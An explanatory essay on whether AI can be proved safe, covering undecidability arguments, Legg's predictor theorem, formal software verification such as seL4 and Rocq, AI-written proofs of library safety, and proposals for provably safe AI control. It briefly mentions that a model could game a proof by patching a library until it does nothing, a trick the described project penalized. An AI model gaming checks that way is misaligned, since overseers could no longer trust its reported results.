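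Friendly AI may also face obstacles unrelated to decidability. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* gives a lower bound on the difficulty of aligning agents, which grows with the number of values they have to agree on and holds even if they have unlimited computing power. It concludes that aligning an AI to "all human values" is intractable. This is a better argument against Friendly AI than the one from Rice's theorem, because it applies to each system that attempts the task. But it limits how many values an AI can take on, and doesn't rule out proving things about an AI with a modest number of them.

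Finding a proof could also be hopeless in practice. Even if a program and its proof together took up only 1,000 bits, less than this paragraph, a search would have to cover about 10<sup>301</sup> candidates. Designers would therefore have to develop the program and the proof together.

Michael Wilson, an AI developer who discussed this with Mahoney on a mailing list, had a fallback in case fully formal Friendly AI turned out to be impossibly difficult. Designers could prove some constraints on the AI's behaviour, then calculate that it will probably stay Friendly within them. Wilson's main worry was that uncertainty accumulates when an AI keeps modifying itself. Over the billion modifications that Yudkowsky had in mind, an independent one-in-a-billion chance of failure at each step would give a 63% chance of at least one failure.

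To restore the original objection, a critic would have to specify a level of capability, a proof system, and a safety property that every Friendly AI must have. The critic would then have to show that no program at or above that level has a proof of the property in that system, or at least none short enough to find. The property can't be one that a simple filter enforces, because a very capable planner with that filter would be a counterexample. Gumbau Mezquita writes about "highly expressive" AGI, but the theorem concerns a verifier that is complete as well as infallible and tractable, and the designer gives up completeness from the start.

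The closest model for such a proof is probably the result that Nintil cited against Friendly AI. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg measured the complexity of a sequence of zeros and ones by the length of the shortest program that generates it. For any predictor, one can build a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of what the predictor predicts, and this sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. So a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be at least about that complex. Legg then argued that beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem hinders mathematical analysis of such predictors.

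This links capability to unprovability, as the critics' argument requires. But mathematicians can't prove that the predictor is powerful, whereas a designer wants to prove that an AI is safe. A commenter on Nintil's post pointed out that a proof could assume an AI is powerful and show that it is then safe. The proof about the chemical plant is a very modest example, since it holds however powerful the planner is. Nintil's author replied that a big gap remained between proofs about simple agents and a proof that a full AI is friendly, but later became more optimistic. According to the post, Legg once thought he had a sketch of a proof that provably Friendly AI is impossible, but it turned out not to be solid.

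## How is software proved correct, and could an AI be built that way?

The reply to the critics depends on people being able to write useful programs together with proofs, which they have done for decades. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because none of their methods is a perfect checker for all programs. Each method requires a sacrifice, and for an AI designer some of these sacrifices would be much more serious than others.

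### Languages in which every program halts

Coq, which its developers renamed Rocq in 2025, is both a programming language and a proof checker. A function in Coq may call itself only on a smaller piece of its input. To add up a list of numbers, for example, a function can add the first number to the result of calling itself on the rest of the list. The list is finite and gets shorter with each call, so the function eventually halts. Coq enforces this rule by checking the function's text, without having to predict what the function will do.

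Every function that Coq accepts halts, but Coq also rejects many functions that would halt, because their code doesn't show an argument getting smaller with each recursive call. The programmer then has to rewrite the function or supply a separate proof that it halts. Idris, a similar language, lets programmers choose which functions must be guaranteed to halt. Both languages also accept processes that run forever, as long as each new piece of output arrives after a finite time. This is useful for a web server, and would be useful for an AI meant to help people indefinitely.

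### A loop with a decreasing counter

Most software is written in languages without such a rule. Programmers using these languages can run a termination prover, which searches for a proof that a given program halts. If the search fails, the tool returns "don't know", so it is incomplete.

The proofs usually depend on a counter, which is a quantity that is always a whole number, never negative, and smaller after every round of the loop. Suppose a program looks up a word in an alphabetical list with *n* entries:

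1. Set *low* to 1 and *high* to *n*.
2. If *low* equals *high*, look at that entry and stop.
3. Let *mid* be the number halfway between *low* and *high*, rounded down.
4. If entry *mid* comes before the word in the alphabet, set *low* to *mid* + 1. Otherwise set *high* to *mid*.
5. Go back to step 2.

The difference *high* − *low* works as a counter. It starts at *n* − 1. Whenever the program reaches step 3, *low* is less than *high*, so *mid* is at least *low* and less than *high*. If step 4 changes *low* to *mid* + 1, then *low* rises by at least one and doesn't pass *high*. If step 4 changes *high* to *mid*, then *high* falls by at least one and doesn't drop below *low*. Either way the counter falls by at least one and stays at zero or above, so the loop ends after at most *n* − 1 rounds. (It actually ends much sooner, since each round roughly halves the counter.)

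The proof does not depend on which words are in the list, so it covers every list. It also exposes mistakes. If the programmer writes *mid* instead of *mid* + 1 in step 4, the proof fails at that step, because when *low* is 5 and *high* is 6, *mid* is 5 and *low* may stay at 5 for ever.

Finding a suitable counter can be hard, and people often have to help. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes how users of Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, often write the counters themselves, along with loop invariants (such as "*low* never exceeds *high*"). Most software developers have never learned the logic needed to do this.

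A programmer can also force a program to halt by building a counter into it. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) did this in *Keel* for a program that processes files from possible attackers. The program starts with one allowance for time and one for memory, both proportional to the size of the file, and reduces them before every loop or memory request that depends on the file. It rejects any file that uses up either allowance, even a harmless one.

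### Approximation and exhaustive search

Abstract interpretation replaces the exact values in a program with a rougher description that is sure to include them, such as a range. Linux uses this method to check small programs that users want to run inside its kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty program could do a lot of damage.

Cai and colleagues give an example of a safe program that Linux rejects. The program has 800 bytes of space. It writes a block of *u* bytes, then a second block of at most 800 − *u* bytes directly after it, so everything fits. But the Linux checker records only that the second block's start and length are each between 0 and 800, not that they add up to at most 800, so it allows for the block ending at byte 1,600.

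This kind of approximation causes false alarms but no false approvals. It also makes loops manageable, because the analysis can widen a range until it covers all the iterations instead of following them one by one.

Model checking is instead limited to systems with a finite number of states. A lift controller, for example, might track which of ten floors the lift is on, whether the door is open or shut, and whether the motor is going up, going down or off, which gives 60 states. A model checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible transition and lists each state it reaches. The list is complete after at most 60 entries, however long the lift runs, and it shows whether the lift can ever move with its door open. If it can, the tool prints the sequence of steps that leads there.

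Large systems are hard to check because every extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states. Engineers therefore often check a simplified model of a system, and must argue separately that the real system behaves like the model.

### Letting the supplier find the proof

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, leaves the supplier of a program with the hard work of proving that it obeys the user's safety rules. The supplier delivers the formal proof with the program, and the user only has to run a proof checker, without needing to trust the supplier.

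Two recent projects use this idea to get programs like the one with 800 bytes accepted. When the Linux checker can't establish that a step is safe, it produces a formula stating that the program reaches this step and the step goes wrong. Software outside the kernel then has to derive a contradiction from the formula. In the example, the derivation is 852 bytes long and has 33 steps, the central one being *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800. The kernel checks the derivation and accepts the program.

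A supplier who can't find a proof can't get a program accepted, however safe it is. The user also has to trust the checker. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is an ideal job for language models because the checker, a small, verified program, will reject any invalid proof they hallucinate. That holds for a good checker, but Cai and colleagues found 13 unknown bugs in one of the Linux proof checkers, which was about 5,000 lines of unverified C code. It accepted some steps without checking them, and an attacker could have used a forged proof to get an unsafe program into the kernel. Cai and colleagues wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved it correct.

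### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. In 2009 it became the first complete, general-purpose kernel with a formal proof of functional correctness, which means that the code always behaves as an abstract specification describes. The kernel therefore never crashes or performs an unsafe operation.

This took a lot of work. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, the proof was 200,000 lines long and covered 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. (Dafny puts the ratio at eight to one for CompCert, a verified compiler.) People wrote the proof by hand and a computer checked it. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and documentation. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) attributes roughly two person-years to building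 the kernel and twenty to verifying it.

The original proof left out the assembly code and the code that starts the kernel, and assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe later proofs that the compiled binary matches the C code and that the kernel enforces its rules about which program may access what. They also explain how they designed the kernel to make verification feasible. Defenders of Friendly AI propose designing an AI with the same aim.

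seL4's *Verification* recommends the kernel for running critical applications next to untrusted ones. This is the filter around the planner again, but in a working product, which makes it a practical counterexample to Waser's claim.

Proofs of this sort seem to keep bugs out. The seL4 project quotes a team that tested compilers with randomly generated programs and spent about six years of computer time on CompCert. As of early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler they had tested for which they could find no wrongly compiled code. The seL4 developers still run tests, partly because the proof assumes that some pieces of code are correct.

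### When AI writes the proofs

Proving fewer than 10,000 lines of code correct took twenty person-years, which used to be a good practical argument against provably Friendly AI. That argument has quickly become much weaker. The newsletter issue *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) reported on a test with 189 small programming tasks. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of them but found a proof for only 3.6%.

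In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that the company's model Claude, in a project with a partner called Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. (A library is a collection of code that other programs use, for instance to read a file format.) EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

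The project took 239 existing fuzz tests, short programs that feed random bytes to a library to see whether it crashes, and turned each one into a theorem about all inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. For every such input, the compiled test program exits normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check, whatever the operating system replies and wherever it places data in memory. No amount of testing could establish this, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Some of the tests also compress data, decompress it and compare the result with the original, and their theorems guarantee that the two match.

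The theorems cover only programs that are compiled for RISC-V, one type of processor, run as a single thread, have all their code in one file and stay within a fixed memory budget. They also rely on a formal model of that processor and of Linux.

The project generated the theorems automatically, Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them. A typical proof ran to about 600,000 lines. Claude found hundreds of real bugs, and for each one it repaired the library and proved the theorem for the repaired version. A model could also make a proof easy by patching a library until it does nothing and so can't crash. To discourage this, the project penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited every change.

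Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. The project then ran 1.7 million random programs on this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases. A proof can only show that a program matches a description, so people still have to check whether the description matches what they care about.

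Lim and colleagues criticize the 123-library project on this point. A fuzz test typically calls a few of a library's functions in one fixed order, and a proof about the test covers only that use. They illustrate this with a small library that opens a block of data, reads from it and closes it. The fuzz test reads once, and the proof that the test never crashes is correct. But reading in several portions is also a normal way to use such a library, and if a program opens 64 bytes of data and makes two 40-byte reads, the second runs 16 bytes past the end.

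They measured the gap for 29 of the libraries. On average, the fuzz tests mentioned 22.1% of the functions a library offers. Lim and colleagues used AI agents to write new tests that call the functions in any permitted order, and these reached 89.3%. The new theorems are harder to prove, and nobody has proved them yet. A proof about one fixed sequence of calls can go through it step by step, but a proof about all permitted sequences needs an invariant that every call preserves, like the condition on *low* and *high* in the word search.

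AI agents have also verified a complete small kernel, xv6, on RISC-V. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that this took 102 days and about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. People don't need to read most of these lines, because Rocq checks them. They do need to understand the statement of the main theorem, which depends on 6,660 lines of definitions, plus formal models of the hardware and other outside components. The definitions are nearly as long as the part of seL4 that people verified by hand, even though computer scientists understand very well what a kernel has to do.

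### Provably safe systems

Many current proposals to apply these methods to advanced AI go back to Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control an AI more intelligent than its makers, because no amount of intelligence lets a system prove something false or do something provably impossible. Their plan has three stages:

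1. Use AI, including neural networks, to discover knowledge and algorithms.
2. Have AI turn these into ordinary code that carries a proof that it meets a specification.
3. Make it a worldwide standard that powerful hardware runs only code with such a proof.

Humans would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI, and AI would never write the proof checker. The plan extends to physical machines. A DNA synthesizer, for example, would not operate without a proof that the requested product is safe. Such a machine could accept requests from an untrustworthy AI, since the validity of a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it.

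Tegmark and Omohundro mostly want to prove limits on what an AI can do, which would make its motives matter less. Yudkowsky's program instead aimed to prove something about an AI's own criterion for choosing actions.

The weak point is the specification. One can feasibly prove that a synthesizer makes only sequences from an approved list. Proving that a new sequence is harmless would require a formal model of the human body accurate enough to trust with people's lives, and no such model exists. Tegmark and Omohundro put off requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" and recommend starting with easier ones, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, a requirement they consider quite easy to write down. That looks optimistic given the example from Lim and colleagues, in which the specification of a three-function library missed a serious bug.

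By late 2025 even some sympathizers had lowered their aims. The newsletter that reported the 3.6% figure dropped "Guaranteed Safe AI" from its name and became *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025). Its author still liked the position paper behind the old name but found it "very scifi". They saw more value in relatively easy, uncontroversial work on the security of AI systems. They also disliked the word "guarantee" because it doesn't suggest several imperfect layers of protection, each covering gaps in the others.

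In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon take over what they called the two really hard steps, generating code that meets a specification and proving that it does. The results of 2026 show that it largely has, at least for software like libraries and small kernels. Lim and colleagues now say the bottleneck is deciding what to prove, the job that Tegmark and Omohundro left to humans.

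### Why training doesn't produce provable programs

All the verified programs above are ordinary code, whereas today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expected that most of the powerful provable systems of the future would not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for formal verification.

The part of a network that a programmer writes is simple. It multiplies numbers by stored weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function and repeats this for a set number of layers. Each pass halts after a number of steps known in advance, and proving that the code does this arithmetic correctly is a normal verification job. But the weights determine whether the network gives good medical advice or helps to write a virus, and a large network has many billions of them. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the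 weights. It starts from random values and repeatedly changes them by small amounts in whatever direction improves the network's score on examples.

A person who writes the word search has a reason to believe that it works, and the proof spells that reason out. Training can produce a network without anyone having such a reason. If two networks score equally well and only one has a short proof of safety, nothing in the score favours that one. A designer can add provability to the score, and researchers do train networks so that certain bounds on their outputs are easy to prove, though this usually makes the networks less accurate. Provability can only be added for properties that somebody can write as a formula.

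Existing proofs about networks are therefore narrow. For example, researchers can prove that slight changes in the brightness of a particular picture's pixels will not change the label a network gives it. Such a proof covers only that picture and does not establish that the label is correct.

Abstract interpretation can produce proofs of this kind, but it has the same weakness as in the Linux example. Suppose a tiny network has an input *x* between 0 and 1. Two units each pass on *x* unchanged, and the output is the first unit's value minus the second's, so it is always 0. An analysis that tracks only ranges finds that both units lie between 0 and 1, so the output could be anywhere from −1 to 1. In a network with many layers, the ranges can widen at each layer until they exclude nothing. More exact methods exist, but they take much more time as the network grows.

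Tegmark and Omohundro propose using a neural network for learning and then discarding it. They argue that networks are good at learning because training can improve their weights gradually, and that this advantage disappears once training is over. If someone could extract the learned algorithm and rewrite it as ordinary code, the code might run just as fast, and an AI could try to prove things about it. Either the network would have to output a description of what it has learned, or another AI would have to work that out from the weights.

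They concede that a system may need general, human-level intelligence before it can turn all its knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late. The code might also be long or unreadable. A network that recognizes faces may have learned a huge number of small regularities with no simple principle behind them, and a faithful translation would contain all of them. Even if the translation were readable, the designer would have no theorem to prove, because nobody has a formal definition of a face.

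Yudkowsky's theorem about trying runs into the same problem, because it requires a written criterion for choosing actions. Nobody writes one for a trained network, and if the network has something like a criterion, it is spread over the weights and people would have to find it first. A designer who wants proofs today can put the network in the planner's place at the chemical plant and verify the code around it. AI has made those proofs easy to produce, but they cover only the actions that the code can recognize.

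## Can a program be safe without any proof that it is?

A program can be safe even if a sound proof system can't prove it safe. The AI that somebody wants to build might be such a program. This gives the critics a stronger argument than Rice's theorem does, because undecidability can't apply to a single program.

### A safe program with no proof of safety

The argument rests on Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. The theorem applies to systems that include basic arithmetic, never prove both a statement and its negation, and have axioms that an algorithm can list. For every such system, there are statements about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove.

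Let *F* be a sound proof system, so that whatever it proves about programs is true. If *F* had a proof for every program that never halts, anyone could decide whether a program halts by running it while searching for a proof that it doesn't. The halting problem is undecidable, so some program *p* never halts although *F* has no proof of it.

We can even write down a program that never halts, although *F* cannot prove that it never halts. Let *p* be a program that goes through the proofs in *F* and halts if it finds a proof that *p* never halts. (*p* can refer to itself because a program can reproduce its own text.) If such a proof existed, *p* would find it and halt, so *F* would have proved something false. Since *F* is sound, no such proof exists, and *p* searches forever.

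Let *t* be the program "run *p*, discard its output, then do the forbidden act". This program is safe because it never gets past *p*, but *F* can't prove that it's safe. *F* can prove that *t* does the forbidden act if *p* halts, so a proof in *F* that *t* is safe would give a proof that *p* never halts.

Gumbau Mezquita uses Gödel's theorem to argue that an AI might be safe even though the formal system used to reason about it can't prove it, because any system adequate for reasoning about a general AI has to include arithmetic. That is correct, but the same limit applies to Rocq, the proof checker in the project that verified 123 libraries, and it didn't stop anyone from proving those libraries secure. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that somebody might verify one fixed general AI at one moment, and objects mainly to the idea that the certificate could still hold after the AI modifies itself.

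*t* is also a very odd program. It behaves exactly like an empty loop, which is obviously safe, and a designer who wanted that behaviour would write the loop. The proof is missing because somebody wrote *t* so that its safety depends on a mathematical question that *F* can't answer.

An open question causes the same trouble in practice. In 1990 nobody could have proved the safety of a program that looks for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and does harm if it finds one. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem, published in 1995, implies that the program is safe. A designer in 1990 would have had to reject the program, but had no good reason to write it.

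### Predictors that are too powerful to analyse

The critics need something like Legg's 2006 theorem to connect unprovability with intelligence, because Gödel's theorem doesn't connect them. Legg started from Solomonoff induction, a mathematically simple method that quickly learns to predict any sequence a program can generate, but that no program can carry out. He wanted to know whether an equally simple and general method exists that a computer could run. The conflict between generality and computability is older than Legg's paper. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces it to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

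In Legg's setup, a predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a sequence of zeros and ones and always outputs a guess for the next symbol. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. The predictor may use any amount of time, memory and data, and nobody has to know when the mistakes will stop. Let a level-*n* predictor be one that learns every sequence of complexity *n* or less, meaning every sequence that a program of at most *n* bits can generate.

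A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 learns any sequence of a million random digits followed by zeros. But a level-*n* predictor must learn all sequences up to complexity *n*, and the trick of reversing its guesses shows that its own complexity is at least about *n*.

Such predictors exist for every *n*. Let *h* be the number of programs of at most *n* bits that generate infinite sequences. A predictor with the numbers *n* and *h* built in can work like this:

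1. Read the *k* symbols seen so far.
2. Run all programs of at most *n* bits side by side until *h* of them have printed *k* + 1 symbols.
3. Find a printed string that starts with the *k* symbols seen so far, and guess the symbol that comes next in it. If there is none, guess 0.

Once *k* is large enough, only the *h* programs that go on for ever produce *k* + 1 symbols, and one of them generates the sequence being predicted. For *n* = 1,000, writing down *h* takes at most about 1,021 bits, so the predictor is hardly more complex than it has to be. But no algorithm can compute *h* for every *n*, because this would require knowing which programs go on for ever, so Legg's argument shows that a level-*n* predictor exists without giving a way to find it.

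Legg then proved that, beyond some level, no proof can identify a predictor of that level either. Suppose a program searches the proofs of a sound formal system *F* until it finds a proof that some particular predictor is level *n*, and then outputs that predictor. The program is short, since it contains only a description of *F*, some code and the number *n*. If the description and code take 900 bits and specifying *n* = 10,000 takes around 22 more, a successful search would generate a level-10,000 predictor from about 922 bits. But the complexity of such a predictor has to be around 10,000 bits, so the search never succeeds. *F* therefore has no proof that any particular predictor is level 10,000, although infinitely many are.

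Legg put the threshold at roughly 1,000 bits for reasonable formal systems. That is only 125 characters of text, so the limit could matter in practice. He concluded that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He also extended the result to reinforcement learning agents, which have to predict future rewards in order to choose actions that maximize them.

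This is the kind of result the critics need, because it covers every program with a certain ability, no matter how it is written. A designer can replace *t* with an empty loop, but can't replace a level-10,000 predictor with an equally powerful one whose power is provable in *F*.

### Legg's argument against Friendly AI

In September 2006 Legg published a blog post called "Unprovability of Friendly AI", which started a debate with Yudkowsky. According to Hibbard's *Open Source AI*, Legg proved that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. This probably matters for Friendliness because a Friendly AI is supposed to do good. If an AI counts as Friendly only if it brings about certain results, a proof of Friendliness also has to prove that the AI can achieve them, and this might be impossible for a very powerful AI.

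Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that the AI would keep its friendly intentions as it developed, not what it could achieve in the world.

The reply succeeds against an argument based on Legg's theorem, which rules out proofs of power but not proofs of safety. For example, the proof about the chemical plant's vent holds even if the planner is a level-10,000 predictor. But the reply leaves out the benefit to people that Yudkowsky's 2001 definition required, since a proof about an AI's intentions doesn't establish that the AI will succeed.

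Hibbard didn't accept the reply. He argued that intentions have to be implemented in something physical, so if nobody can prove that an AI will meet a constraint on the physical world, nobody can prove that it will maintain a constraint on its intentions.

Hibbard's objection is partly right. A chip is a physical object, and no theorem guarantees that it won't break. But Yudkowsky's proposed theorem, like the original proof for seL4, assumes working hardware. Engineers then need good evidence for that assumption, which they can get by testing chips, without knowing everything the AI could achieve. The objection has more force over long periods, because an AI that keeps moving to new hardware, or that has enemies who tamper with it, will need to protect the physical basis of its intentions. Whether it can do so does depend on its abilities.

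Ben Goertzel, a former director of research at the Singularity Institute, also came to think that provably Friendly AI is out of reach, but for less technical reasons. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) point out that a proof might depend on properties of the AI's environment. It would then need a formal model of that environment, and physics has no complete and consistent theory on which to base one. They add that they would love to be proven wrong. Their argument is strong against proofs that an AI will have good effects, but much weaker against proofs about how it chooses its actions.

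Legg doesn't seem to have kept the claim after the proof sketch failed, though the theorem about predictors is a separate result and still stands. When he argued with Yudkowsky again in 2008, he made a practical objection that didn't depend on a proof of Friendliness being impossible. He expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first would probably come too late to affect the outcome. He preferred to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, even if it wasn't certain to be safe.

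No one else quickly turned the sketch into a proof either. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) sides with the pessimists but observes that earlier arguments for their view lacked proofs or rigour.

### Does an AI need that much power?

A level-*n* predictor must learn every sequence up to complexity *n*, including sequences that take absurdly long to compute. An AI in our world doesn't have to predict those, so Legg's theorem matters less than it would if every useful AI had to be a level-*n* predictor for some large *n*.

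The same paper shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that some program generates a sequence and, from some point on, always prints the *n*th symbol within 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. One short predictor learns every sequence of this kind, however complex. After seeing *n* symbols, it runs every program of at most *n* bits for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps, keeps those whose output matches the symbols so far and extends beyond them, and uses the alphabetically first of these to predict the next symbol. Eventually the remaining programs include one that generates the sequence, and every wrong program ahead of it has been eliminated because its output stopped matching or it ran too slowly.

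So the theorem depends entirely on sequences that exceed this time limit again and again. At the 300th symbol, the limit is about 10<sup>90</sup> steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Legg calls such sequences practically impossible to compute. If our world produces only sequences that are feasible to compute, a predictor can be general enough for it, and that generality can be proved in about half a page.

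But nobody could use this predictor. After 300 symbols it would need around 10<sup>181</sup> steps to make its next prediction, and it might make an enormous number of mistakes before it stopped making them. A useful AI has to learn quickly on a real computer. Legg suggested restricting both the sequences and the predictors, and perhaps also asking how fast the predictors learn, but he expected the analysis to be much harder. His theorem leaves open whether anyone could prove the abilities of a fast predictor that is good enough for our world.

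Legg's forecast has come true in one respect, since developers find out what a neural network can do by testing it rather than by proving theorems about it. But they do this because nobody understands the trained weights well enough to prove such theorems, and there is no sign that Gödel's theorem is the obstacle.

### Stronger axioms

A safe program that cannot be proved safe in one system may be provably safe in another. If we add to *F* the axiom that everything *F* proves about programs is true, the new system can carry out the argument above for *p*, so it proves that *p* never halts and that *t* is safe. But there is also a safe program that the new system cannot prove safe, and the same is true of every system made by repeating this step.

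Turing studied towers of such systems in his doctoral thesis. He showed that if a program never halts, this can be proved in some tower. This doesn't solve the halting problem, because finding the right tower can be as hard as determining whether the program halts.

Each new axiom is also something that people have to trust. If it is false, the proof checker may approve a harmful program. In the extreme case, somebody could add "*t* is safe" as an axiom, and the proof would be one line long and worthless as evidence. The axiom that *F* is sound is a much better bargain, since anyone who relies on proofs in *F* already believes it. (An AI that has to trust its own proof system is in a more awkward position, because of Löb's theorem.)

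Proofs about Legg's predictors require far more new axioms. New axioms can raise the threshold by only about as many bits as they contain. To prove that any predictor is level one million, people would need axioms containing roughly a million bits, or 125,000 characters, and no shorter set could replace them. It is hard to see how anyone could know that so many unrelated axioms were true.

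## Does finite memory or guaranteed halting remove the problem?

The theorems so far apply to programs with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, and in 2009 Robin Lee Powell argued on SL4 that the halting problem is therefore irrelevant to them. Melo and colleagues propose a different restriction, building only AIs that are guaranteed to halt. Either restriction can make safety decidable under the right conditions, but deciding it is usually infeasible in practice.

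### A closed machine must halt or repeat itself

Powell was answering Clark's claim that a mind with a fixed goal would get stuck in an endless loop. The argument came from a published theorem about realistic computers, and it gives a method for deciding whether a program halts:

1. Count the possible states of the processor and memory together, and call the number *N*.
2. Run the program for up to *N* + 1 steps, ticking off each state as it comes up.
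3. If the program halts, answer "halts". If a state comes up a second time, answer "runs for ever".

One of these must happen, because the machine has only *N* states, and a program that returns to an earlier state repeats forever.

A checker with somewhat more memory than the program it examines can always get the answer, given enough time. Clark objected that if a computer with infinite memory has limitations, a real computer surely has them too, but the programs a real computer checks also have finite memory.

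Powell's method works only on a closed machine, one that receives no input while it runs. If messages come in, the same state can lead to different next states, so a repeated state no longer proves that the program is looping. Safety is still decidable because a model checker can follow every possible message from every state, as with the 60-state lift, and its answer holds however long the machine runs. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't prevent verification when memory is fixed.

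### How many states a computer has

Powell also thought the method was practical, but this rested on an arithmetic mistake. Powell took the number of memory states to be the square of the number of bits. On that count, one megabyte has about 70 trillion states, and a list of ticks for them would fit on a large hard drive. But each extra bit doubles the number of states, so *b* bits have 2<sup>*b*</sup> states, not *b*<sup>2</sup>. One kilobyte has about 10<sup>2466</sup> states, and for one megabyte the number of states is about 2.5 million digits long.

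The people who proved the theorem had warned, in a passage Powell quotes, that *N* would ordinarily be far too large for a practical algorithm. Powell disagreed because a programmer can split a program into small functions and test each one separately. Splitting does help, and it is common practice in software verification. But Powell had in mind functions that use a few megabytes, and exhaustive testing becomes impractical at far smaller sizes. A function with 100 bits of memory, enough for a dozen letters, can run for 2<sup>100</sup> steps before it repeats a state. At a billion steps per second, this takes 40 trillion years.

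A checker can do without the list of ticks by running two copies of the program, one at double speed, and waiting until both are in the same state. This takes only about twice the program's memory, but the wait is about as long.

No general method can always tell whether a program halts within *n* steps while taking far fewer than *n* steps itself. McCarthy (2006) described this finite version of Turing's theorem in a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text. If the checker predicts that the program will halt within *n* steps, the program loops for ever; otherwise it stops at once, well before step *n*. The checker is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

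This doesn't prevent shortcuts for particular programs, such as the counter that proved that the word search always ends.

Clark had raised the practical difficulty in 2000, on the Extropians' list. Clark wrote that if a machine with a limited tape searches for a counterexample to a conjecture, nobody knows a shortcut for telling whether it will stop before the tape runs out. Rogers (2000), in *Finite state machinery*, replied that one can always predict what a finite machine will do next, with a known error rate, and that this is often more useful than knowing how it will end. For safety, predicting the next step is useful if something can block it, like the filter at the chemical plant, but much less useful if the harmful step looks harmless when it happens.

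A memory limit can also change the question. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a program that looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the search stops at 999,999,999,999,999, the program certainly halts, but it no longer tests the conjecture beyond that number. Similarly, the result of an exhaustive check of an AI on one computer may not hold once somebody installs more memory.

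The LessWrong post *can a finite physical device be turing equivalent* argues that real computers can count as Turing-complete because the same code would still work if they had more memory. A designer would normally prefer a proof that covers all memory sizes, and such a proof may be much easier to find. For example, the proof that the plant's vent stays shut takes a few lines and does not refer to the size of the planner's memory.

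### Programs that always halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025, the journal version of their 2024 preprint) starts with an ordinary neural network whose input is always *L* bits long. The network always halts, so one could in principle decide whether it is aligned by running it on all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs and checking every output with the paper's judge function. Melo and colleagues say this check is intractable.

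They suggest keeping such checks to a size of about 2<sup>80</sup>, not something like 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. Even at 2<sup>80</sup>, a million computers that each tested a billion inputs per second would need 38 years, and 80 bits is only ten letters of text. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments has 10<sup>5000</sup> possible prompts of length 1,000.

A language model generates text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, and nothing guarantees that it ever will. Developers therefore cut it off after a fixed number of pieces. But an AI agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop, which may have no such limit. Melo and colleagues point out that some recent methods deliberately lengthen a model's reasoning by suppressing the end marker and adding the word "Wait".

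They propose several ways to guarantee halting. A counter could limit the total number of steps. A hidden parameter could gradually push the model into a final state that no input can get it out of. Or the AI's goal could include a penalty that rises with time until it outweighs any possible reward for carrying on. The counter seems by far the safest of these, because a designer can prove in a few lines that it works. The penalty works only if the AI actually pursues the goal its designers wrote down, which is a large part of what they wanted to prove.

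The more serious trouble is with a general claim in the paper. Melo and colleagues write that if the halting of autonomous systems is decidable, their other non-trivial properties are decidable too, "especially their alignment". This is false without a further condition. Take any program *M*, and define a function *f* on the whole numbers as follows:

- *f*(*n*) = 1 if *M* halts within *n* steps
- *f*(*n*) = 0 otherwise

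For any program *M*, let *f*(*n*) be 1 if *M* halts within *n* steps and 0 otherwise. A program can compute *f*(*n*) by running *M* for *n* steps and checking whether it has stopped. This program always halts, and one can even write it in Coq, since it only has to count down from *n*. But *f*(*n*) is 0 for every *n* exactly when *M* never halts, so an algorithm that could tell whether any always-halting program always outputs 0 would solve the halting problem. If the program performs the forbidden act instead of outputting 1, the same argument shows that safety is undecidable for programs that always halt.

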